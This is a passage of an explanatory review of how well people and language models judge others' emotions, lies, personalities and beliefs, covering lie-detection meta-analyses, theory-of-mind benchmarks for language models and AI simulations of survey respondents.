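Some of the models' advantage may come from consistency, though. A bored student gives erratic ratings, while a model trained on the writing of millions of people may come close to a large group's pooled rating. If a model beat one student but only matched the pooled ratings of ten, it would have made fewer careless errors than the student without detecting anything that people in general miss.

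*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared how well people and language models identified the emotions that writers had reported for their own posts. Six people and five models read each post and decided which of 27 emotions it expressed, if any, and the researchers took the majority view of each group. For most emotions, the models' majority view agreed with the writers' labels better than the human readers' did.

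Neither group did well. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two sets of labels agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they agree completely. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 for both groups, depending on the emotion. Suppose that a tenth of writers felt proud and that a reader labels a tenth of the posts "pride". If she chose those posts at random, she would still agree with the writers 82 per cent of the time, mostly on posts without any pride. If she agrees 90 per cent of the time, she has gained 8 of the 18 percentage points between chance and complete agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.44, but she has missed half of the proud writers.

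The labels a machine learns from can also limit its accuracy. Most collections of emotional speech contain labels from observers, so a model trained on them learns what a speaker seems to feel. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' labels of podcast clips and tested them against what other speakers said they felt. In one set of recordings, people talked for about two minutes and then rated how positive and excited they were.

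Their measure of agreement is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On positivity, the observers' averaged ratings agreed with the speakers' own at 0.35. The best model, which had some extra training on self-reports, also reached 0.35. On excitement, the observers did not agree with the speakers at all, and the models hardly did. One model that analysed voices predicted the observers' ratings of excitement fairly well (0.48), but not the speakers' own (0.03).

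The models did much better when speakers talked about something that mattered to them personally, with agreement on positivity rising to between 0.6 and 0.8. The language model gpt-oss-20B classified which passages were personally significant and also made some of the best predictions on them, so it may have partly selected passages that were easy for it to judge. The result still makes sense, because a woman describing her divorce probably reveals more about her mood than one describing her commute.

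El-Tawil and colleagues also compared two ways of collecting the self-reports used to score observers. In a second set of recordings, actors rated their own emotions after watching themselves on film. Observers agreed with these reports far better, at 0.78 for positivity and 0.56 for excitement. This may be because acted emotions are more obvious. But people who watch themselves on film also see their faces as others do, and they may adjust their reports to match. Ickes's targets watch themselves too, so his scores may overstate how well perceivers know what a target felt at the time.

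No published study seems to have given a language model Ickes's full task of writing down what the target was thinking at each stop. Rating a mood or choosing among 27 labels is easier because the researcher has already listed the possible answers. A model might recognise from a transcript that a man is anxious without guessing that he is worried about boring his companion.

### Telling lies from the truth

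Asking people what they think works only if they answer honestly. In lie-detection experiments, researchers score judgments against whether the target was lying, which they ideally know because they arranged it. The scoring then depends much less on the target's memory and self-knowledge.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who judged whether statements were true or lies, without training or special equipment. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Given equal numbers of truths and lies, they would have called 57 per cent of the statements true.

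Professional experience makes little difference to how accurately people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo found no significant advantage for experts. Another meta-analysis from the same year, covering 108 studies and 16,537 people, found that professionals such as police officers and judges were right 55.5 per cent of the time and other people 54.2 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Confidence, age and education did not predict accuracy either. The weak effect of experience fits the customs officer's problem, since she can't learn from lies she never finds out about.

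The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman nevertheless claimed to have found a few dozen "wizards" among more than ten thousand people, each of whom did very well on more than one test. Bond and a colleague replied that luck could account for them. If 10,000 people each judge 20 statements by guessing, about 59 of them will get at least 16 right. But if those 59 take a second test of the same kind, probably none of them will score that high again. The dispute therefore depends on whether the wizards kept succeeding under controlled conditions more often than luck would explain.

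Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that judgments of whether someone is lying depend more on that person than on the judge. Some people look honest whether or not they are telling the truth. Judges believed liars with a credible manner more often than they believed truthful people without one.

Those who believe some people are exceptionally good at detecting lies can object that laboratory lies are the wrong test. On Ekman's theory, strong emotions leak through the face and behaviour when the stakes are high, and a student lying for an experiment has little to lose. That could be true of some lies, but most experts are not persuaded. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) cites a survey in which deception researchers had a low opinion of leakage as a sign of lying.

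People might be bad at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few useful ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), by Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond, tested these explanations in four meta-analyses. It found that people's judgements mostly follow signs that do go with lying, but that those signs are weak. Making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently should therefore help more than teaching people what to look for.

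A little arithmetic shows how much weak signs matter. Suppose that truthful statements contain more checkable details than lies on average, and that both follow bell curves of the same width whose averages lie *g* standard deviations apart. A judge who draws the line halfway between the two averages will be right with probability

Φ(g / 2),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For checkable details *g* is about 0.49, which makes the judge right 60 per cent of the time. To be right 90 per cent of the time from a single sign, she would need a gap of about 2.6 standard deviations, more than five times as large.

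Combining several signs of lying, or interviewing people in a way that makes lying harder, makes lie detection more accurate. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) collected accuracy estimates for these methods in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* and calculated a new one for computer programs that classify written or transcribed statements. The table also includes figures for unaided people and for the language models that Markowitz and Levine tested.

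| Method | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| People without training or aids | 54% |
| Language models following instructions | 55% |
| Judging only by checkable details | 60% |
| Combining several signs, in theory | Up to 68% |
| Trained people coding a statement's content | 70% |
| Interviews that make lying mentally harder | 71% |
| Programs trained on labelled statements | 74% |

The figures come from different sets of lies, so a gap of a few points between rows means little. But within the research on harder interviews, accuracy was 56 per cent with ordinary interviews and about 15 points higher with the harder ones. As in Eyal and colleagues' final experiment, the improvement came from better evidence rather than better judges.

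### What the lie-detecting programs have learned

The 74 per cent figure is an average over 3,653 programs from 97 datasets. Two unrelated methods, content coding and more mentally demanding interviews, have similar figures, and Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling between 70 and 75 per cent. If that is right, statements contain enough information to be judged much more accurately than unaided people judge them, but not with near-certainty.

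Before the test, the programs learned from many statements of the same kind, labeled true or false, which people in lie-detection experiments rarely get to do. When researchers tested programs on a separate set of data, accuracy fell by nearly 5 points on average. In some studies it dropped to chance when the subject changed, as when a program trained on false opinions had to detect false intentions. Such a program may have learned only how people lie about one subject.

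Some programs may have learned nothing about lying. A quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews, with genuine ones from TripAdvisor and fakes written by paid online workers. A program can separate the two using differences between how travellers and paid workers write. Only 12 per cent of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. In another quarter, researchers inferred who was lying from evidence such as a court's verdict or onlookers' impressions. A program that scores well against onlookers' impressions has learned to reproduce human judgements, which Bond and DePaulo found to be little better than guessing.

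Accuracy also varies widely between settings. After adjusting for other features of the studies, Loconte and colleagues' model predicts about 80 per cent for experiments conducted online and about 62 per cent for those conducted in person, which most resemble the classic experiments with human judges. The in-person estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 45 to 76 per cent, but accuracy in person may be closer to the 54 per cent for human judges than the overall average is.

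Newer technology has brought little improvement. Large language models, most of which worked from instructions alone, did about one percentage point worse than much simpler statistical programs. Smaller language models trained specifically for the task did about 3.5 points better than the simple programs. The reviewers searched for studies in March 2025, so the results don't cover the newest models.

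Markowitz and Levine had four later language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a 2026 model from DeepSeek, judge whether 700 statements were honest. The statements came from hotel reviews, trials, opinions about friends, and interviews about cheating. Each model judged every statement under seven sets of instructions, each based on a different theory of deception. For half of the judgements, it could consult passages from the main publications on the theory. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.6 per cent of the time, almost exactly the human average from earlier research.

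The passages made no difference to accuracy. The choice of theory changed accuracy by at most 8 points, but it had a large effect on how often the models judged statements to be true. The models called 88 per cent of statements true when their instructions were based on truth-default theory, which holds that people normally tell the truth and believe each other, and 32 per cent when they were instructed to look for checkable details.

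The models in this test had the same kind of evidence as people and did about as well, although the study did not have people judge the same 700 statements. The trained programs did better largely because they had more data. Even so, these programs may be more useful than their weaknesses suggest, because people are so poor at the task. Loconte and colleagues cite recent experiments in which people who could adjust an accurate program's verdicts tended to make them worse.

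### Judging personality

Judgements of personality concern what someone is usually like, so a judge can draw on years of evidence. Researchers normally use five broad traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They usually check the judgements against a questionnaire that the person being judged fills in about himself.

The best-known claim that machines judge people better than people do comes from a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell. They had 86,220 volunteers complete a 100-item personality questionnaire and share their Facebook "likes", the pages and products they had publicly endorsed. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the likes and answers of some volunteers, then used it to predict the traits of others. Its predictions correlated 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for ratings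 by Facebook friends who filled in a short questionnaire about the same people.

The number of likes that the model needed depended on which human judge it had to match.

| Human judge | Likes the model needed to do as well |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or flatmate | 70 |
| Family member | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

The wives and the model had different evidence, so this comparison can't show that the model reasoned better. A wife remembers arguments and holidays, and has probably never read through her husband's likes. The model had no memories of him, but it had learned from the questionnaire answers of tens of thousands of other people. It could be trained to associate liking a certain band, for instance, with a tendency to call oneself untidy. The wives had no such training. They also answered a much shorter questionnaire than their husbands had, which makes their judgements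 look less precise than they were.

The study measured accuracy against the volunteers' ratings of themselves, which also favoured the model because it had learned to predict those ratings. If a man is more anxious than he admits and his wife knows it, her correct judgement counts as an error. Youyou and colleagues partly met this objection by checking the judgements against other facts, such as drug use, political attitudes and health. The model's judgements predicted several of these better than the friends' judgements did, and in some cases better than the volunteers' own ratings. But likes can reveal such facts directly, whatever the person's personality. Liking a politician's page, for example, reveals someone's politics.

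Language models can judge personality without this special training, but so far less accurately. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes earlier research in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated people's personalities from their Facebook posts, and the ratings correlated with the people's self-reports at 0.29 to 0.33. Another team found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 with a version of ChatGPT, and the model's confidence poorly predicted whether it was right.

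Personality has proved harder still to judge from real conversation. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Most of them also answered a ten-item personality questionnaire. GPT-4.1 Mini and two open models estimated these answers from the transcripts. The highest correlation between estimated and actual answers for any item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", and the highest for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. Many of the other correlations were close to zero or negative.

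When the researchers ran one of the models three times on the same interviews, it gave nearly the same trait scores each time, with reliabilities from 0.81 to 1.00. Random variation between runs therefore can't explain the low accuracy, and averaging more runs would not have helped much. Asking the models to reason step by step did not raise accuracy either.

More evidence helped, up to a point. With 100 words of an interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 words, the best correlation rose to about 0.22, and the full transcript did not improve on that. A conversation about recent events may reveal little about some traits, however long it lasts. For example, a man describing his mother's illness has few occasions to show whether he is untidy or likes art.

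The short questionnaire also lowers the models' measured accuracy. A ten-item test has only two items for each trait, so a person's score depends partly on how he happened to read them. If a questionnaire has a reliability of *r*, even a judge who knew the person's true trait could expect a correlation of no more than √r with his score. With a reliability of 0.64, that limit would be 0.8. Correcting for this would raise an observed correlation of 0.25 only to 0.25 / 0.8, or about 0.31, so the questionnaire can explain at most a small part of the models' errors.

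We can't yet conclude that people are better at this task. The friends and spouses in Youyou and colleagues' study had known the targets for months or years, while the models in Zhu and colleagues' study had only one interview. No strangers read the same transcripts, and the models were fairly small and have since been followed by newer ones. A fairer test would give the same interviews to strangers and current models, then compare their judgments with what the target's friends say and with the target's own account.

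## Tests of social understanding given to language models

Language models do far better on psychologists' standard tests of theory of mind than at judging real people's personalities from interviews. Researchers usually give the model a written story and score its answer as they would a person's. Many of these stories have been in print for decades, often with the answers, so a model may pass by recognising a story from its training data.

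### False-belief stories and the changes that broke them

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, one of the researchers behind the study of Facebook likes, claimed that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. In the version he published in 2024, he tested eleven models on 40 false-belief tasks. Some tasks followed the pattern of Maxi's chocolate. In others, a character finds a container with a misleading label, such as a bag marked "chocolate" that holds popcorn. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories by hand to rule out memorised answers.

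GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks and GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes GPT-4's performance as comparable to that of six-year-old children. Each task had eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model earned credit only if it got all eight right. If GPT-4 was equally likely to succeed on every version, and its errors were independent, it would have answered about 96.5 per cent of them correctly (0.965⁸ ≈ 0.75).

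Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had replied to Kosinski's first version within weeks. He changed small details in the stories so that the character no longer had a false belief. In one, the bag of popcorn is transparent, so the character can see what is in it regardless of the label. GPT-3.5 passed the original story but often failed altered ones like this. Ullman concluded that the model had probably not learned theory of mind.

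Keller and Eisenmann describe later work by Pi and colleagues, who found that many of these errors disappeared when the story spelled out what the change implied. The models could apparently represent a belief but did not infer what someone would see through a clear bag. The failure is therefore less fundamental than Ullman suggested, but it is still a failure at mindreading, because knowing what people believe requires knowing what they can see.

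James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a wider set of tests and compared them with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat the human average on false beliefs, hints and irony, but did badly on faux pas stories, where Llama 2 did better than people. Both faux pas scores were misleading. GPT-4 had tended to avoid saying whether the speaker knew about the blunder, but it did well when the researchers asked which was more likely. Llama 2 tended to say that the speaker didn't know, even in altered stories where the speaker probably did. Because the speaker never knows in a real faux pas, a model can score well on those stories by always giving that answer.

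Critics suspected that GPT-4 had seen many of the published stories in training, although Strachan and colleagues had added new ones. When another team wrote all its tests from scratch, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people.

### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested four such models (GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini), as well as Claude with its reasoning switched off.

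The models made few mistakes on the standard tests. GPT-5 made one partial error across tests of first-order and second-order false beliefs, stories about lies, jokes and bluffs, and the Imposing Memory Task. Some of the other models' errors were reasonable. In one story, a boy is cleaning the kitchen when a bag of flour bursts, and his father walks in and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't noticed the mess. Scores this close to the maximum can't show whether one model understands other minds better than another model does, or better than a perceptive adult does.

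De Haan and colleagues then wrote new stories with Ullman's kinds of alteration, because his own stories might have been in the models' training data. They gave half credit for answers that were nearly right or that the model later corrected, and the table averages their scores. The last column covers two kinds of alteration on which almost every model failed.

| Model | Five kinds of altered story | Two hardest kinds |
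|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

Without reasoning, Claude made the sort of mistake Ullman had found. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake had just put the toys in. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of mindreading.

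In one of the hardest stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The expected answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, on the assumption that he will see the flower as soon as he comes back into the room. Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest because he hadn't seen the move. The researchers suggest that the right answer is obvious only to someone who pictures the room.

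That may be so, but the answer key is open to dispute. The story ends by saying that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and a reader could fairly take the question to be about where he expects the flower to be as he walks in. No people took this test, so we don't know how many would have agreed with the key. The test also had only one story of each kind. Hu and colleagues raise a broader worry that as altered stories get trickier, they test general reasoning more and theory of mind less.

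### Stories written by a program

Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, used a program to generate new stories so as to avoid familiar ones. Characters move between rooms at random, except for a few planned events. For example, Bob might see Alice leave for one room but not be there when she later moves to another. The model then has to say where Bob thinks Alice is. Twelve students got 96 per cent of such questions right.

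GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 had perfect scores on the classic false-belief story. On randomly generated stories with the same number of events, GPT-4 scored 75 per cent and R1 87 per cent. Part of their success on the classic story therefore seems to come from having been trained on it.

A later revision of the paper added models from 2026. On second-order questions about stories with 100 events, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, released years apart, differed by only nine percentage points. Each model answered questions about 100 stories, so that difference could be due to chance, but the true gap could also be as large as 20 points. The students' score of 96 per cent probably comes from first-order questions, so it isn't a fair standard for this harder task.

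The models did better on a factual question that had the same answer as the belief question. Instead of being asked where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is, they were asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her. Getachew and Saparov treat the factual question as a test of whether a model can follow the story at all, but the question also identifies the relevant event. To answer the belief question, a model has to work out that the answer depends on the last moment the three were together, and that step is a large part of mindreading.

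The errors varied by model. GPT-4 often replied that it did not have enough information. R1 reasoned at such length that it ran out of space before answering. An OpenAI reasoning model, o3-mini, did best on first-order questions and worst on second-order ones, where it often named the first room in which the characters had met. Running out of space results from a limit on processing capacity, much as a person can lose track of a long story, but a developer can raise the model's limit by giving it more space.

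### Seeing false beliefs everywhere

A good mindreader also has to notice when someone's belief is true. Benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from another team suggest that some reasoning models are poor at this. The stories resemble Maxi's but are reworded to make pattern-matching harder. The character knows that the object has been moved in some stories but not in others.

| Model | Character's belief is false | Character's belief is true | Average |
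|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

A model that assumed everyone was mistaken would score 100 per cent in the first column and zero in the second. The two OpenAI reasoning models lean towards this assumption, as Llama 2 did on the faux pas stories. If tested only on false-belief stories, o1-preview would have seemed flawless. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be better balanced, but the results show why a test needs both kinds of story.

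### How the ability appears during training

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) studied two families of open models, Olmo 2 and Pythia, in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. The models' makers had released copies saved at many points in training, and testing these in order is something like testing a child every few months.

In one of the 192 passages, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. In other versions, he watches her move it. Each version stops just before naming the place where David thinks the wine is, or where he goes to get it. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to "garage" and "fridge".

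Neither size nor training data was enough alone. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but it learned from only about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and never did reliably better than chance. The smallest Olmo 2 model learned from 4 trillion tokens and did no better. Only the two larger Olmo 2 models improved, both late in training. The first success required far more language than anyone encounters in a lifetime. A person who took in 30,000 words a day for 80 years would reach about 900 million words, several thousand times fewer than the largest Olmo 2 model learned from.

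Even then the ability was fragile, because the word "thinks" made the largest model more likely to choose the garage whether or not David had watched the move. As the model got better at predicting where a mistaken David would go, it suddenly got worse at saying what a well-informed David thinks. It made this error even about Marta, who had moved the wine herself. The further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant mostly improved predictions of where a mistaken David would go, and did not remove the bias.

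The model learned to report where the wine was at the start and end of the story before it could answer questions about where characters believed it was. But it never learned to say who had put the wine in the garage, and usually named Marta. This is odd, because answering the false-belief question by reasoning requires keeping track of who did what. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have a set of overlapping sensitivities to language instead of one ability to reason about minds. They could study only models whose makers release saved copies, which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so stronger models may have got past this stage.

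### Knowing what someone thinks and acting on it

A person who knows that Maxi is wrong about where his chocolate is will normally expect him to look in the wrong cupboard. Language models don't always make that connection. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests it with short everyday stories. In one, a can of crisps in a supermarket has mould inside, and Mary picks it up and walks to the till. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the problem, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable.

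GPT-4o answered about 96 per cent of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 49.5 per cent of those about behaviour and 15.3 per cent of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent on the last kind, so the model was making a consistent mistake. It judged Mary unreasonable for ignoring something right after answering that she didn't know it. Reminding the model of its first answer and advising it to think about what the characters knew raised both of the lower scores above 90 per cent. An early reasoning model, o1-preview, narrowed the gap without such help but did not close it.

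Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory of mind benchmarks for language models are broken for a related reason. The benchmarks measure what they call literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone will do. People generally use such predictions when they decide how to act, so we can learn something about how a person will behave by testing their predictions. We can't assume that a language model uses its predictions in this way. Riemer and colleagues want tests of functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a particular partner.

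They had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a perfect player would earn 1 point a round. They measured how far a player fell short of this, a quantity called regret:

regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (r* − r),

where T is the number of rounds, r* is what the best player would have earned in a round and r is what the player earned. Someone who chose at random would have a regret of about 1. The researchers also asked each model to predict the opponent's moves, and calculated the regret it would have had if it had acted on its own predictions.

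| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had used them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The largest Llama 2 model almost always correctly predicted its opponent's next move in rock-paper-scissors, but its own moves were more or less random.

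These models are several generations old, and GPT-5 successfully adapted to its opponents in Sohail and colleagues' version of the game, which suggests that the gap is shrinking, at least in simple games. The gap may remain in richer settings, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes models' stated predictions as an unreliable guide to what they do. Researchers have begun to build the kind of test Riemer and colleagues asked for, such as *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of functional theory of mind for agents that act in an environment.

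Most tests also make it obvious that the model needs to think about minds. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides mindreading into two steps: deciding whether and how deeply to consider someone's thoughts, and then working out what those thoughts are. The question "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" already reveals the answer to the first step. When the researchers asked models how many levels of nested thought each question in two benchmarks required, GPT-4o was nearly perfect, which suggests that the difficulty of these benchmarks lies in the logic.

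In everyday life, the hard part can be noticing when to think about another person's motives. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) describes a colleague in a hot office who asks you to open the window. You get up without thinking about why he asked. You start to wonder only when you have to squeeze past his desk and notice that he is nearer the window than you are. A model that analysed everyone's motives all the time would waste effort and suspect plots where there were none, and a test made only of belief questions wouldn't reveal this problem.

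### Emotional intelligence and the eyes test

Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The questions describe a situation and ask what someone is probably feeling or how best to handle it. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in earlier studies of the same tests. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions, and the old and new versions were about equally difficult for the 467 people who took them.

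A lead of 25 points is large, and stronger models were available even then. But the answer keys come from experts and theories of emotion, so the result shows that the models agree with experts more often than the average person does, not that they have insight beyond the experts. If the experts are right, that agreement may make a model a sensible source of advice.

These tests also describe people in a few sentences, with no history, so they reward knowledge of people in general and can't show how well a model would judge a particular person.

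Models have also taken the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. In a 2024 study by Zohar Elyoseph and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 26 and 27 out of 36 on two attempts, about the same as the general public in the test's original study. Google's Bard scored 10 and 12, close to the 9 expected from guessing. Strachan and colleagues later found that GPT-4o did better than people with upright photographs but worse with upside-down ones, and that it repeatedly made the same errors. People also find upside-down faces harder, but GPT-4o's performance dropped more, which suggests that it relied more on seeing faces upright.

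The doubts about the test's answer key also apply to models, and the photographs have been public for over twenty years. GPT-4o's result is good evidence that a machine can learn how people commonly interpret a pair of eyes, but it shows almost nothing about whether the model could tell what the person in the photograph was feeling.

### Matching people's answers or their methods

Hu and colleagues think that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because they mean different things by "having" it. One question is whether a model that reads about an action infers the same mental state as a person who sees it. Another is whether the model uses the same process to get there. Favourable studies, such as Kosinski's, mostly compare answers. Sceptics such as Ullman alter the test stories to find out whether the process is like ours. Both sides could be right, since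 a model can give the same answers as people by a different process.

In the mirror test, an animal shows that it recognises itself by touching a mark on its own forehead. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its head whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but this would not show that the test is bad for animals. Similarly, a model might pass a false-belief test without understanding beliefs, even if the test works well for children.

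Neither matching human answers nor matching the human process is quite the right standard for a machine that might understand people better than people do. Under the first standard, the machine fails wherever it is right and people are wrong. Adults in the director task, for example, sometimes reach for an object that the director can't see. A machine that never did this would resemble people less but keep better track of the director's view. Under the second standard, a perfect copy of the human process would presumably inherit our lapses and our limited working memory.

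Riemer and colleagues argue that a capability is best defined by the problem it solves, separately from the method. A system could predict someone perfectly without an explicit model of her mind, for instance by relying on a clue that always accompanies her beliefs. On this view, a system could be superhuman at mindreading without computing as we do.

Van der Meulen and colleagues describe programs that already work without explicit mindreading. One learned from records of people negotiating over coloured chips and did about as well as a program built to reason about its partner's beliefs. Maia, a chess program that learned from human games, predicts a player's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible options. Both programs show that a different method can achieve some of the same results as mindreading, though neither shows that a machine has surpassed people at it.

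The strongest objection is that a clue which works in familiar cases may fail in new ones. The mirror-test robot would touch its own forehead if it saw a red dot on somebody else, and Claude followed the pattern of the classic story even though Adu's flower was in plain view. Knowing the process helps us judge where a system will go wrong, but the process doesn't have to be human. If a system kept succeeding with unfamiliar people and situations, the objection would not apply to it, whatever went on inside it.

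Such tests soon become unreliable. Hu and colleagues point out that developers can keep updating a commercial model with new test questions, which makes it appear more sophisticated without changing how it works. It is harder to prepare a model to interact with an unfamiliar partner than to answer questions about a published story.

It is less certain whether a machine can succeed with strangers without something like a human life. In their introduction to the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) argue that trust, reputation, fear of exclusion and mortality shape how people read one another, and that even our biases can be useful because they save time and foster trust. They doubt that engineers can simply separate mindreading from these other parts of human life. But they also suggest that AI need not aim for human-like social intelligence, and that machines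 without it might avoid some of our weaknesses.

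## Machines that predict, persuade and comfort people

Predicting what people will say, changing their minds and making them feel better don't require mindreading, though a machine that does any of these can seem to understand people. A pollster can predict an election without knowing any of the voters, and a sympathy card can comfort a widow its author never met.

### Simulating a thousand people

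In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues tested whether a language model could answer questions as 1,052 specific American adults would. They later repeated the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the figures below come from the repeat study.

An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they did all three again. The researchers gave the model information about a person and told it to respond as that person would. They left out survey questions that largely repeated the interview.

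| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The original version became known for a score of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score was normalised. The simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

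On the newer figures, the best simulation scores 72.8 per cent and the retest 79.5 per cent, a ratio of 92 per cent. But a predictor that assigns everyone the most common answer, using no information about the individual, reaches 75 per cent by the same division. The simulation scores 13.5 percentage points higher than that predictor, which is about two-thirds of the 20.2-point gap between the predictor and the retest.

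By the earlier reasoning about repeated answers, the noise ceiling here lies between 79.5 and about 89 per cent, and it isn't the same as the retest score. The simulation therefore reached between 82 and 92 per cent of the best possible score, and a better simulation could exceed 100 per cent on the normalised scale.

Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Reducing the transcripts to bullet points lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent, so the model hardly relied on how people said things. A careful human reader could make many of the same inferences. The study compared the simulations with statistical models and with the participants themselves, but not with people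 who had read the interviews, so it can't show that the model understood anyone better than a person would.

The simulations failed to predict what individuals did with money in games, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's choices differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21 on average. The simulation with the most information, drawn from two hours of conversation and a long survey, missed by 0.29, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). That information was of no use in predicting how generous people would be, though it helped a good deal in predicting what they would say. The simulation's choices were also closer than people's to the ones that would earn the most money.

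### Twins that resemble everyone

A digital twin is a language model given extensive information about a person and instructed to answer as that person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm, and compared 164 of their responses with the twins' responses.

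The researchers measured accuracy by how far the twin's answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a woman answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 83 per cent. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
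| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The hundreds of extra answers did not significantly improve the twins' accuracy over the demographic facts. They did improve the correlation, but only to 0.20, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Inconsistent human answers can't explain such a low correlation. Even if the answers had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for this would raise the correlation only to 0.28.

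An earlier test of twins from the same group of people had reported 88 per cent of retest accuracy. The contrast shows how much the result depends on the measure. Suppose a survey asks people how much they enjoy holidays and visits to the dentist. A model that answers 6 and 2 for everyone will be close to most people's answers and rank the two activities correctly for nearly all of them, but it can't identify the rare person who likes going to the dentist.

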